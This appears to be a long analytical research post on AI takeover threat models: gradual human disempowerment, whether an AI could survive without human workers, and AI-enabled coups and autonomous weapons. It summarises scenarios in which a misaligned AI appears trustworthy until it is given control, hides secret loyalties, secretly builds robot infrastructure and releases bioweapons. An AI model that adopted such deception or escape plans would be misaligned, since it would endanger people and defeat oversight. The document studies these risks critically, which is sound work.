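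Honest AI advisers are probably the most important part of Davidson's case. Another commenter on the paper doubted that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences would give them wisdom they lacked. Someone who doesn't want to hear that his comfortable life is ruining his grandchildren's prospects may get an assistant that never mentions it. He could end up badly off even though the assistant followed his wishes at every step. A more insistent assistant might prevent this, but he would have to choose it over a more pleasant one.

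Davidson tried to make the best case for the opposing view and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for particular markets. Customers want AIs that flatter them and give them an advantage over other people. People who profit from slightly misaligned AI adopt beliefs that justify using it, and they dismiss more truthful systems as biased. Sensible investors keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority.

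This scenario requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for years without becoming misaligned enough to attempt a takeover. Davidson doubts this would last, because millions of very fast AIs would be working on alignment during that time. His objections are fairly persuasive against the idea that nobody would be left in charge, but they are much less reassuring for people who own no capital. He accepts that a few people could gain extreme power through ordinary competition, without planning to seize it.

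### How long people can bargain

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to examine how long mutual need would protect people. In the model, people receive a share x of all resources and AI gets the rest. AI makes resources s times as productive for people, whose wellbeing is 1 − e^(−sx). Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) at productivity 1, so they need a share of 1/s to be equally well off afterwards. For example, if AI makes resources ten times as productive, people need a tenth of them.

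The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without people. Let x̄ be the share needed to keep human labour and institutions going. If the AI doesn't care about people at all, a deal that benefits both sides exists only when

θ < 1 − max(x̄, 1/s)

If s is 10 and x̄ is 0.05, the limit is 0.9. An AI that would lose 40% of its productivity without people would give up as much as 40% of the resources to keep them working, and people need only 10%. An AI that would lose 5% would give up at most 5%, which leaves people worse off than before AI existed. In this model, the bargain ends because AI becomes less dependent on people, and greater ability doesn't end it by itself.

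Once the AI is fully independent, people's only leverage is the damage they could do. In the same example, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce with all the resources. As the AI becomes more productive, a fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction of that output. Both sides could then accept a peaceful agreement that left people poorer than they were before AI, because refusing it would leave people even poorer.

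Mohseni assumes that AI will have its own goals, become independent and be harder to hurt, but concedes that new kinds of human work might keep appearing. If AIs remain tools, the bargain is between whoever controls them and everyone else, and the same calculation applies. This is close to the outcome Davidson thinks is more likely.

### Whether there would be time to correct it

Davidson thinks people can wait and respond to gradual disempowerment as it develops. A coup or a hostile AI may be unstoppable by the time it becomes visible, but a slow process gives people years to study it, with AI to help them. If everyone were losing power, they would all want to stop it.

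Jedlička thinks history gives reason to expect such resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. The gradual scenarios include many ways a problem can make itself worse, but hardly any in which it provokes a reaction that slows it down. They also assume much the same thing happens everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. One large bloc that kept people in charge would be enough to prevent global disempowerment.

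Resistance may fail because, as Christiano argues, states that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Jedlička also admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, so while their example is good evidence that people will resist, it gives little reason to think they will win.

Change may be sudden even if AI improves smoothly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that choose between human and machine workers. If firms mix the two, the human share shrinks steadily as AI improves. But if each firm uses only people or only machines, a small improvement can put all the human-only firms out of business at once. In the second case, voters might see little reason to act until they had lost most of their bargaining power.

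People also need to be able to tell what is going wrong. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking of AI work cannot expand nearly as fast as the work, and that automation removes the junior jobs in which people learn to check. Using one AI to check another can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. The paper warns of a "Hollow Economy" with a lot of measured activity and little human control, though it suggests that AI-driven practice could rebuild expertise. Davidson's extra years would therefore be much more useful to a society that used them to train people to check AI work.

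### How much people have handed over so far

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. They asked whether a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgments, or lead to actions that didn't fit the user's values. The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, apparently sent them word for word, and came back for more. A few regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

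Users rated conversations with moderate or severe problems more favorably than the average conversation, which fits Davidson's worry that people will choose flattering AIs. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, the problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different kinds of people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

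The study looks at single conversations with one company's product. It mostly measures the potential for harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. A person who lets Claude write all his love letters may still have full control of his job and his vote. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about companies, governments and cultures, and the study has no data on these. Sharma and colleagues mention that British members of parliament appear to use AI to help write speeches, but a politician can use an AI-written speech to defend a policy that people chose.

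Figures for how much work AI does would also be insufficient to show whether people had lost control. A company might let AI write all its software while its directors could still dismiss the AI and hire programmers, whereas a company that automated much less might lose the only employees who understood its accounts. A useful measure would show whether people could overrule the systems and how long they would need to learn to work without them. Chat records cannot show either, and data on present use cannot show whether a loss of control would be permanent.

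### If people tried to take control back

A peaceful loss of control may still depend on force in the background. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues write little about conflict and assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would hold off a revolution. Christiano describes a "bloodless" version in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. They try to respond, but they have to do so through the same systems.

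Suppose voters in the imaginary country elect a government that promises to put people back in charge of taxes and benefits. Companies sue to enforce their contracts and threaten to leave. Officials ask the ministry's AI what will happen, and it gives an honest forecast that pensions will go unpaid for six months because nobody remembers how to run the payments. The government gives up, though no one has threatened violence, and the next government may well do the same.

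But if ministers accept the losses and send engineers to disconnect the machines, a contract cannot physically stop them. The disconnection would fail only if someone or something kept the engineers out, or if the consequences were so terrible that people reconnected the machines. Dependence could be that severe if the systems ran food distribution and hospitals. Even then, a patient government could spend ten years training staff and building manual backups before it disconnected anything. Dependence alone would not defeat this plan, but rivalry with other countries might, or voters might lose interest, either on their own or because the AI systems persuaded them to.

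The British monarchy is an imperfect precedent for losing power quietly while keeping the title, since others gained real power partly through their ability to use force. Charles I was executed in a struggle with Parliament, and James II lost his throne. Later kings gave way with those examples in mind.

Force would also matter in Mohseni's model, because weapons that protect data centres reduce people's leverage by limiting the damage they can do. Those weapons need not be autonomous. The British government sent soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death. Human police could similarly guard data centres against a minority, although they might refuse to guard them against most of the country.

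People can therefore lose control gradually without weapons being used, as long as they are divided, badly informed or unwilling to give up what going back would require. A determined majority would be much harder to stop by peaceful means. The claim that resistance makes force necessary is therefore still partly right, but this does not support the stronger claim that a bad transition always requires autonomous weapons.

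### Whether a peaceful loss is a catastrophe

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people could remain numerous and well off while losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. The paper counts this loss as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. Depending on AI isn't enough by itself, since people already depend on electricity and can still decide how to produce it.

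The loss could also be partial. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he often thinks about what fraction of humanity's potential people can expect to lose, without drawing a sharp line between moderate and drastic losses. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that discussions of losing control disagree about what control means, and quotes Kulveit and colleagues' description of people "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Many people already have little control by that standard, so a loss of control would mean that nobody had any, or only a handful did.

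Davidson objects to treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might carry out their wishes better than they could, as a good manager does for a business owner. He thinks refusing to hand over control to such an AI could be a grave mistake. People lose nothing important as long as they can dismiss the AI, as an owner can dismiss a manager, but if dismissal becomes impossible, they have to hope that the AI stays well aligned.

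Mohseni cites the argument that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. But people would have no recourse if it began to treat them worse or wanted the land on which they grew their food. A permanent loss of control is a bad outcome even if the first generation lives very comfortably. Whether it is nearly as bad as extinction depends on how later generations live and how much one values self-government for its own sake.

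## Whether an AI could survive without a physical workforce

Mohseni's bargain lasts only as long as AI needs people, and at present it needs them for almost everything physical. A data centre needs constant electricity and cooling. Technicians replace its broken parts, and other workers run the power stations and repair the transmission lines. Its chips come from factories that rely on machines and very pure materials from many countries. An AI that killed all these people, or drove them to stop work, would soon shut down. This is the strongest reason to doubt that software alone is enough for a takeover.

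Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a self-sufficient AI population as AI systems together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots that sustain them. If every human suddenly died, this population could keep making copies of itself indefinitely. To stay switched on, the AIs would have to keep repairing and replacing their equipment. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power sources. Cotra points out that an AI able in principle to run a power station would still be in trouble if people had always run the stations and there were no robots to take over.

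In another post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses farming to show how far off this is. Tractors and harvesters have made farms much more productive, but if nobody could do farm work, output would fall to zero, just as it would have in the Middle Ages. She thinks the same is true of every major industry. The production of AI has not reached what she calls adequacy, the point at which an industry's machines can produce something without people, however slowly.

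In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, though nobody has counted them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed, and added that much of what these people know is not written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable to do so, and that more capable AIs could work out the rest by experiment. Her reply is reasonable if the AIs learn while the experts are still alive, but after a massacre they would have to experiment while their existing chips wore out.

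### Turchin's requirements

Alexey Turchin, who devised the extinction scenario with engineered diseases, nuclear strikes and drone swarms, thinks an AI that wants to kill everyone and outlive them must first have robotic infrastructure that works without people. Ideally, this infrastructure would have five properties:

- Concealment: nobody notices it before the final attack.
- Rapid killing: the AI can kill everyone at once, so nobody has time to retaliate.
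- Independence: it needs no human labour.
- Rapid construction: the AI can build it in weeks, before rival AIs catch up.
- Better computing: it gives the AI much more computing power than ordinary chips do.

If these properties are missing, people have ways to fight back. They could attack a visible robot factory before it was finished. If some of them survived the AI's first attack, they could bomb the data centres or cut off their electricity.

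Turchin thinks nanotechnology is almost the only thing that meets all five requirements, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. But many people consider both nanotechnology and superintelligence improbable, and the combination even more so. He thinks this explains much of the scepticism about AI risk, so he proposes a scenario that requires neither.

In this scenario the AI first takes over one country, perhaps by staging a coup or advising a politician who wins an election. It rules through human puppets to avoid alarming anyone. Then robots build more robots for about a year, preferably underground. Some are humanoid so that they can operate machinery designed for people. The AI releases its diseases only after this buildup.

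The year spent building infrastructure is the weakest part of the plan. Turchin says it must grow to roughly the size of the world economy, but he also wants it to stay secret. A government could hardly hide an industry that used as much steel and electricity as all the others combined. Turchin admits that hiding it could be difficult and that the AI's country would be most vulnerable during this period. Other AIs might also use the time to take over other countries.

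One commenter suggested that the AI would not need secrecy. If it could develop a data centre maintained by robots, companies would happily buy it and help with whatever the AI couldn't yet do. The robots' part of the economy would gradually outgrow the human part. When the AI eventually wanted people's land, it might look more like a powerful landlord evicting tenants than an invading army. The commenter compared this to the enclosures in early modern England, in which landowners fenced off land that villagers had shared. This route would be slower than a covert one and would depend on people's willingness to cooperate.

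### How few robots could rebuild industry

Turchin's commenters also disagreed about how much infrastructure an AI would need. One thought a single robot might be enough if it had a roomful of equipment and some rooftop solar panels, since a world emptied by disease would be full of useful scrap. Another suggested that the AI would operate the robot remotely and use it to build a crude second robot from car parts. The two would then build two more, and the number would keep doubling. A sceptic replied that each new generation would be clumsier and less reliable than the last, and that the work would wear out the original robot.

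What matters most here is how many working successors each robot can build before it breaks down. If this number is b, then N₀ robots become

N = N₀ × bⁿ

after n generations. With b = 2, a thousand robots become about a million in ten generations. With b = 0.8, they dwindle to about 107. One commenter observed that a single factory might contain a thousand robots, which would certainly protect the AI against a few accidents. But if b is less than 1, a larger number at the start only delays the end.

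Chips are the most likely reason for b to stay below 1. A commenter pointed out that solar panels last 25 to 30 years and some types may be fairly easy to make, but chips are much harder. The commenter also thought today's supply chains make the problem look worse than it is, because people designed them to be cheap at a large scale rather than simple. Robots could draw circuits with electron beams, which would be far slower than the usual method but might need much simpler machines. The amount of computing each robot needs also matters, because if controlling one robot took 10,000 high-quality processors, an AI might run out of scavenged chips before it could make new ones.

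We still don't know whether the plan would work, because nobody has tried anything like it. An AI with a choice would surely prefer to wait until people had built more robots.

### Letting people build the robots

In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional scenario written as a forecast, the United States and China keep racing to build more advanced AI. By December 2027, senior American officials trust a misaligned AI called Agent-5. It could plausibly attempt a coup, but it decides to wait because people could probably still shut it down.

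Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs make the same argument about the US in Beijing. Both governments create special economic zones where companies can build factories with little red tape. Investors provide trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs come to work in the zones for very high salaries. Agent-5 directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million robots a month.

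In the scenario, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree in 2029 on a joint successor, which the two governments believe will keep the peace. By 2030 the robots have filled the zones, and people are in the way. The successor releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread without symptoms, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. In a short summary of the scenario, the AI also uses the bioweapon only once there are enough robots.

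The scenario's growth estimate is based on the fact that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. A fully robotic economy might therefore double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for the present world economy. Even at that rate, a robot economy starting at a hundredth the size of the human one would need almost seven years to catch up. Growth in the story is faster because the AI converts existing factories and trades with people.

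This plan assumes that people will want the robots, that nobody who could stop the AI will discover its intentions for two and a half years, and that the robots will soon be able to replace the workers who built them. The first assumption is easy to believe. Many new weapons are built in the scenario, but most of the new industrial capacity goes into building more factories, and the drones only kill people who survive the disease. The arms race probably matters more than the weapons themselves, because it gives both governments a reason to remove red tape.

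### General-purpose robots in late 2026

Robots are still a long way from replacing those workers. On 21 October 2026 Tesla announced that it had begun making Optimus, its humanoid robot, on a production line in California. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, hopes to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. Tesla gave no current production figure and no date for commercial sales, according to UDN's *特斯拉Optimus人形機器人 拚明年底出貨*. La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica* reports that the robots made this year will stay inside the company for testing and data collection.

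Chinese companies account for about 97% of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China now builds almost every humanoid robot shipped worldwide*. In July, TMTPost's *订单排到2027年，谁在支撑人形机器人的“量产元年”？* collected forecasts, not delivery counts, of Chinese shipments for the whole of 2026.

| Humanoid robots | What the number represents |
|---|---|
| 62,500 in 2026 | Forecast for China by the research firm GGII |
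| 50,000 in 2026 | Forecast by Morgan Stanley |
| 40,000 to 50,000 in 2026 | Forecast by Nomura |
| 20,000 a week by the end of 2027 | Musk's target for Tesla |
| 1 million a month by the end of 2028 | Fictional output in *AI 2027* |

The scenario's fictional output is 12 million robots a year, about 240 times Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2026. If production doubled every year, reaching that level would take about eight years, so the scenario would be about six years too early. The comparison is rough because production could grow faster once AI ran the factories.

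How long the robots last is just as important. The number in service is roughly

robots in service = weekly output × weeks that each robot lasts

If Tesla met its production target, there would never be more than about 20,000 robots in service if each lasted only a week, but eventually 5.2 million if each lasted five years. ETV Bharat describes reliability as a major hurdle for Optimus. Even 5.2 million is well below the tens of millions of people who Cotra guesses sustain AI today, though one robot might do the work of several people by working through the night.

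Some evidence suggests that humanoid robots can do useful work. La Opinión reports that a robot made by Figure spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where it handled materials and helped with assembly and inspection during the production of more than 30,000 vehicles. The Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for about $16,000. But a car plant is much more orderly than a mine or a storm-damaged power line, and the Figure robot worked alongside people.

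Cotra and Lee interpret this kind of progress very differently. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is probably their software, which could improve quickly. Lee thinks hands are also a serious problem, because human hands have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. He also expects that, for a long time, it will be cheaper to have specialised machines do 95 to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. His favourite example is a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier. Its maker has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere.

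Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, who knows the history of robotics well, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. His doubts apply especially to the plan in *AI 2027*, which relies on companies buying robots because the robots are profitable. They apply less to an AI that already controls a government and is willing to overpay for robots.

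### Keeping people at work

An AI without a physical workforce could also leave people alive and have them do the work. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for important physical tasks.

In the interview, Cotra asked Lee about a society in which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hoped people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thought the AI might need only thousands of workers if millions of robots did the rest, but Lee thought it would need far more, because the jobs robots couldn't do would be scattered around the world. For example, if the AI needed a material from a mine in Chile, it would need someone at that mine.

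The number of workers an AI needs determines what kind of control would be enough. An AI might secretly bribe, deceive or blackmail a thousand people, but to keep tens of millions at work it would need to control something like a government or a large part of the economy. People might keep working under such control, since most already work for organisations whose aims they did not choose. One of Turchin's commenters pointed out that police officers arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, so an AI that controlled the computer wouldn't need robots to make arrests.

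Paying people to work for the AI would succeed only if they didn't know what they were working towards, or didn't care. Workers who learned that the AI would kill them as soon as robots could replace them would have a strong reason to stop. The plan would be much more stable if the AI intended to keep people permanently.

Coercion can work even when people know the AI's intentions, but it needs force. The AI would have to rely on human guards, who could also rebel, or on machines that threaten the workers. This is the one case in which the AI's need for workers might lead directly to a need for autonomous weapons.

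### Building without factories

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI ruin* that a sufficiently intelligent system could gain overpowering abilities "independent of human infrastructure" if it had almost any way to affect the world. His example needs hardly any human workers. An AI emails DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, then bribes or persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, without revealing that it is an AI. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds machines he calls diamondoid bacteria, which copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at a set time.

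Yudkowsky means this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. He says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that he has heard this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes.

*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, describes the work of the Nanofactory Collaboration, which set out in the early 2000s to build diamond structures by putting atoms in place mechanically. The group hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In one simulation, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five to leave a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A later simulation suggested that the tool would always work, which the physicist finds hard to believe.

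Only one team in the collaboration, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, did experiments. It spent ten months on diamond and obtained just a few blurry images of the surface. The team then moved to silicon, where it flipped a tiny mechanical switch but added no atoms. The physicist can find hardly any work on building with diamond this way after 2013.

This history shows that good calculations can miss practical problems that stop a project. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since the project was small and short of money. The Nottingham team also used the tip of a microscope, whereas Yudkowsky's plan begins with proteins, which already build complicated machinery in living cells. But somebody has to find out which proteins would assemble into a factory. If this took thousands of failed attempts, the AI would need a laboratory and trained staff, not just one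 person with a beaker. Yudkowsky's argument therefore assumes that the AI can do nearly all the work by calculation, which is much easier to believe of a superintelligence than of an AGI with the abilities of a good chemist.

Like a pathogen, his machines would be weapons but probably not autonomous ones.

### Hands and weapons

A workforce doesn't have to be armed. The need for workers is easy to confuse with a need for armed force because robots could supply both, but a robot doesn't need a weapon to replace a transformer, any more than the electrician who does the job today.

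An AI that commanded a million armed drones would still shut down if nobody maintained its power stations, and it would need people or other machines to charge and repair the drones. The objection that an AI could not survive without a physical workforce therefore applies equally to an AI with autonomous weapons and one without, so it does not support the idea that an AGI transition can go badly only if there are autonomous weapons.

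A physical workforce that can build tractors can probably also build armed drones. A treaty might keep such weapons out of the world's arsenals, but an AI that controlled enough factories could make its own.

People could use the AI's dependence against it, but they might do themselves great harm. Turchin notes that AI, unlike humans, needs a constant supply of electricity. In a modern city, though, the grid that supplies the data centre also supplies the hospitals and waterworks. People could safely disconnect a few isolated data centres, but if the AI were running in thousands of places, they might have to black out whole regions, and some of them would die.

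### Disasters that leave the AI dependent, or destroy it

Many bad transitions would not require AI to survive without people. If a few people seized power with AI's help, they would presumably keep workers alive to run the power stations. In a gradual loss of control, people would go on maintaining the machines because it is their job. An AI that ruled through paid workers could also deprive humanity of its future without killing anyone.

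An AI might not survive a disease that killed 99% of humanity, even if it needed only tens of millions of people. The 80 million survivors would be a more or less random selection, and few of them would be chip engineers or live near the mines it depended on. An AI that understood this would avoid releasing such a disease. A human attacker might still release one, and so might an AI that only wanted to reduce the number of people who could resist it and misjudged how many would die.

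An AI without robots could still cause human extinction if it didn't have to survive. Turchin accepts that an AI could kill everybody and itself. A person might have given it a destructive goal, or it might not care what happened after it completed its task. One commenter pointed out that an AI with no plan to survive would have many more ways to attack.

An AI could also make the mistake of attacking people before it can survive without them. Another commenter criticised the machines in the *Terminator* films for starting a nuclear war before they had enough robots, because the war damaged their ability to build more. A superintelligence would presumably notice this problem in advance. An AI that was brilliant at biology but had a poor understanding of chip supply chains might not, and it could kill people even though it would itself shut down a few weeks later.

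## Armed forces that no longer need soldiers

An AI that kept people at work by force would need guards, and human guards can rebel. Human rulers have the same problem. A president who wants to ignore an election has to find soldiers or police who will arrest the winner, and a general who wants to clear a square has to find people who will shoot into the crowd. Autonomous weapons make an AGI transition more dangerous mainly because they could remove this need for other people's cooperation.

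In his 2019 post, Bogosian still thought autonomous weapons were more likely to be good than bad. But his most serious worry had become who would control them in a domestic power struggle, which he considered more important and more neglected than accidents or moral dilemmas.

### When soldiers refuse

Bogosian gave three recent examples of soldiers or police who withdrew their support from a government. All three are real but more complicated than in his brief summary.

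In Armenia, some unarmed soldiers in uniform joined the crowds in Yerevan on 23 April 2018, and Prime Minister Serzh Sargsyan resigned the same day. The protests had already been growing for days, so it is hard to tell how much the soldiers influenced his decision. Bogosian dates the Sudanese case to 2018, when the protests began, but the army did not break with President Omar al-Bashir until April 2019. Soldiers protected a sit-in outside the military headquarters in Khartoum from other security forces, and the generals then removed him. Less than two months later, paramilitaries and other forces attacked the sit-in and killed many of the demonstrators. In Bolivia, police mutinied in several cities in November 2019, and President Evo Morales resigned after the head of the armed forces publicly suggested it. People still argue about whether this was a popular revolt or a coup.

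So soldiers' refusal is a check on power, but it doesn't always favour democracy. The Bolivian case can be read as the army protecting voters or overruling them. An army of machines that obeyed the lawful president without question would prevent military coups against elected leaders, but it would also leave nobody to stop an elected leader who became a dictator.

A simple formula shows why the number of people matters. Suppose a plot needs n people to do something plainly illegal, and each goes along with probability c. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them comply is

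P = cⁿ

If each participant independently has a 95% chance of staying in a plot, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of keeping them all. The chance rises to 60% if it needs ten people and 95% if it needs only one. Autonomous weapons help the plotter by reducing the number of people needed, even if people are no more willing to break the law than before.

The formula exaggerates how well refusal protects people. Soldiers watch what their comrades do, plotters choose units they trust, and most plots can survive a few refusals. In May 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing. The government jailed him, and the troops went in under another commander. Still, each extra participant might refuse, warn the victims or talk to a journalist.

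### How a leader could do without them

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power.

Most directly, military and government leaders could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to them alone. Much of this could happen legally and for good reasons. A defence minister who replaces a thousand border guards with armed robots can truthfully say that fewer young people will die. If the robots took orders from the minister's office, they might look like any other unit in the chain of command until the minister gave an order the guards would have refused.

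The second danger is secret loyalty. The people who run an AI project could train its systems to serve them while appearing to serve the customer. Military robots trained this way might pass all their security tests and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. The plot could need very few people, and the generals who bought the robots wouldn't have to be among them. It wouldn't be easy, because the plotters would have to hide the training from colleagues, and the hidden loyalty would have to survive any later retraining by the army.

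Finally, senior people in an AI company or a government could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. They could use it to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers until they had enough power to stage a coup. This resembles Karnofsky's takeover by software, except that humans would be in charge. The plotters might need autonomous weapons only at the end, or not at all.

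Amodei similarly argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that replacing personnel could remove a constraint on autocrats, who today need people to carry out their orders. There are often limits to how inhumane those people are willing to be. He imagines a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one. The swarm could defeat any other army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen around.

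Amodei worries most about the Chinese government, which combines strong AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies that lead in AI come second. They have safeguards against turning the army and the intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those safeguards. He ranks AI companies below autocracies with large data centres. The companies have the expertise and the computers but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. Amodei himself runs an AI company that supplies American defence and intelligence agencies, which gives him an interest in the view that democracies should arm themselves with AI, though hardly in the view that companies like his need watching.

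Two governments with equally good drones might deter each other from attacking, but Amodei points out that each could still repress its own citizens, who would have no powerful AI of their own. A balance of power between states therefore doesn't protect against a coup inside one of them.

### Whether surveillance and human police would be enough

A leader might get the same result with human police if AI identified the people he could trust. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could read and interpret all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so explicitly. It could also detect disloyal groups as they formed. AI companions that had talked with people for years might persuade them to accept a level of repression that most populations would rebel against. He thinks it possible that surveillance and propaganda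 alone would be enough to take over a country.

Surveillance raises c in the formula without changing n. If AI identified the officers most likely to refuse, and the leader dismissed them before giving the order, the average willingness of the rest might rise from 0.95 to 0.999. A plot that needed 100 people would then have about a 90% chance of keeping all of them, so surveillance would help the leader nearly as much as replacing his soldiers.

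East Germany is a reason to doubt that surveillance is enough by itself. Its secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and a huge network of informers in a country of 16 million people. But when tens of thousands of people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the assembled forces did not attack them. With better surveillance, the government would have known more about the marchers, but its men would have been no more willing to shoot them. The government would have had to find out which of its own men would shoot, and it never had a tool that could do this reliably for a whole army, though AI might provide one.

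The defeated leader with the launch codes therefore has options besides a robot army. People have long staged coups with human soldiers, so seizing power does not require autonomous weapons. A bad transition of this kind also requires keeping power permanently, which is harder with human soldiers because guards grow old and their replacements may have relatives among the protesters. Nevertheless, the same family has ruled North Korea since the 1940s with human police and soldiers. Machines that always obeyed would probably make such a regime last longer, but nobody knows how long one with human police and very good AI surveillance could last.

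Bogosian doubted that autonomous weapons would help much against rebels. In an emergency, an army can send the crew of an anti-aircraft gun to guard the presidential palace, but it cannot use an automatic air defence system that way, so a military made up mostly of complicated machines might leave its ruler with fewer guards. He also cited research that found mechanised armies do worse against insurgencies, because troops in armoured vehicles alienate the population. He concluded that there were only weak reasons to expect autonomous weapons to make revolutions harder, though he acknowledged some risk of severe autocracy.

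This argument is persuasive for warships and missile batteries, but much less so for small, cheap machines that can follow individuals, which would be good at the work an air defence system cannot do.

Bogosian also expected obedient machines to commit fewer atrocities overall. They have no desire to rape anyone, and much ethnic violence comes from soldiers and policemen acting on their own prejudices, sometimes against their government's wishes. He may well be right about that kind of violence. But a government that wanted a massacre would benefit from the same obedience, and the risk of a permanent dictatorship depends on such governments.

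### Forces that fight for an AI

A misaligned AI could benefit from autonomous forces by seizing them or by being put in charge of them. On the invented scale used earlier, an AI needed an ability of 80 to take over without ready-made forces and 60 with them. The difference represents the skill it would need to assemble its own forces undetected, whether by recruiting people who might inform on it or by getting factories to build robots without anyone asking what they were for.

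To seize an army, an AI has to break into well-protected systems and hold them while their owners try to get them back. Being given control of one probably takes less technical skill but much more patience, because the AI only has to seem trustworthy until commanders depend on it. Commanders would also have a reason to hand over control quickly, since an army that waits for human decisions may lose to one that doesn't.

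A human coup could bring about such a handover. A commenter on Forethought's paper argued that anyone who attempts an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters have to trust the AI to take over the country, and they cannot easily use people to control it because the plot is meant to avoid involving those people. Thousands of officers in a normal army might notice the machines behaving oddly, but the plotters might have only a few people who could notice, all busy with other work.

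The commenter also thought that a successful human coup would be good news in one respect, because if AIs took over a country on someone's orders and then handed that person the power, alignment would seem to be working. The two dangers therefore trade off to some extent, since machines that reliably obey are ideal for a dictator, while machines that only appear to obey endanger everyone, including the dictator.

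Hardware other than weapons could also lower the threshold. Amodei notes that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, and he doubts that it needs a physical presence at all, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. An AI with an army would still need a workforce.

### Why an AI might arm itself

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a self-improving AI would tend to become a military one, almost regardless of its original purpose. If its goals cover the whole Earth, or it aims to exist for a very long time, it will come into conflict with others who have different plans. It will need the means to win these conflicts to achieve its goals.

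Its possible opponents are the people who made it and could switch it off, the nation states, other teams that are building AI, and any AIs those teams have already built. The rival teams may be the most urgent problem. If 1,000 teams were due to succeed at random moments in a single year, the average gap between one success and the next would be

8,760 hours ÷ 1,000 ≈ 9 hours

An AI whose goal was to be the only one would have very little time before a rival appeared, though Turchin and Denkenberger admit that most AI teams work on narrow systems, so the actual gap would be longer.

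The argument is meant to apply to benevolent AIs as well. An AI that wanted to protect everyone from dangerous rivals would have to be able to reach everyone and beat the rivals. Two benevolent AIs might arm against each other because neither could be sure the other was honest about its goals. An AI with a mixture of goals might put them aside until it had won, much as civilians become soldiers when war breaks out. Victory is also easier to measure than human happiness, so it is a convenient goal for a machine.

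Thorstad's doubts about power-seeking apply here too. An AI that wants to finish a proof, or to run a hospital well, doesn't need to defeat anybody. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that an AI that doesn't aim to dominate would probably have so little effect on world events that we can ignore it. This seems wrong, because an assistant that a billion people consult every day could have an enormous effect without wanting to dominate anyone.

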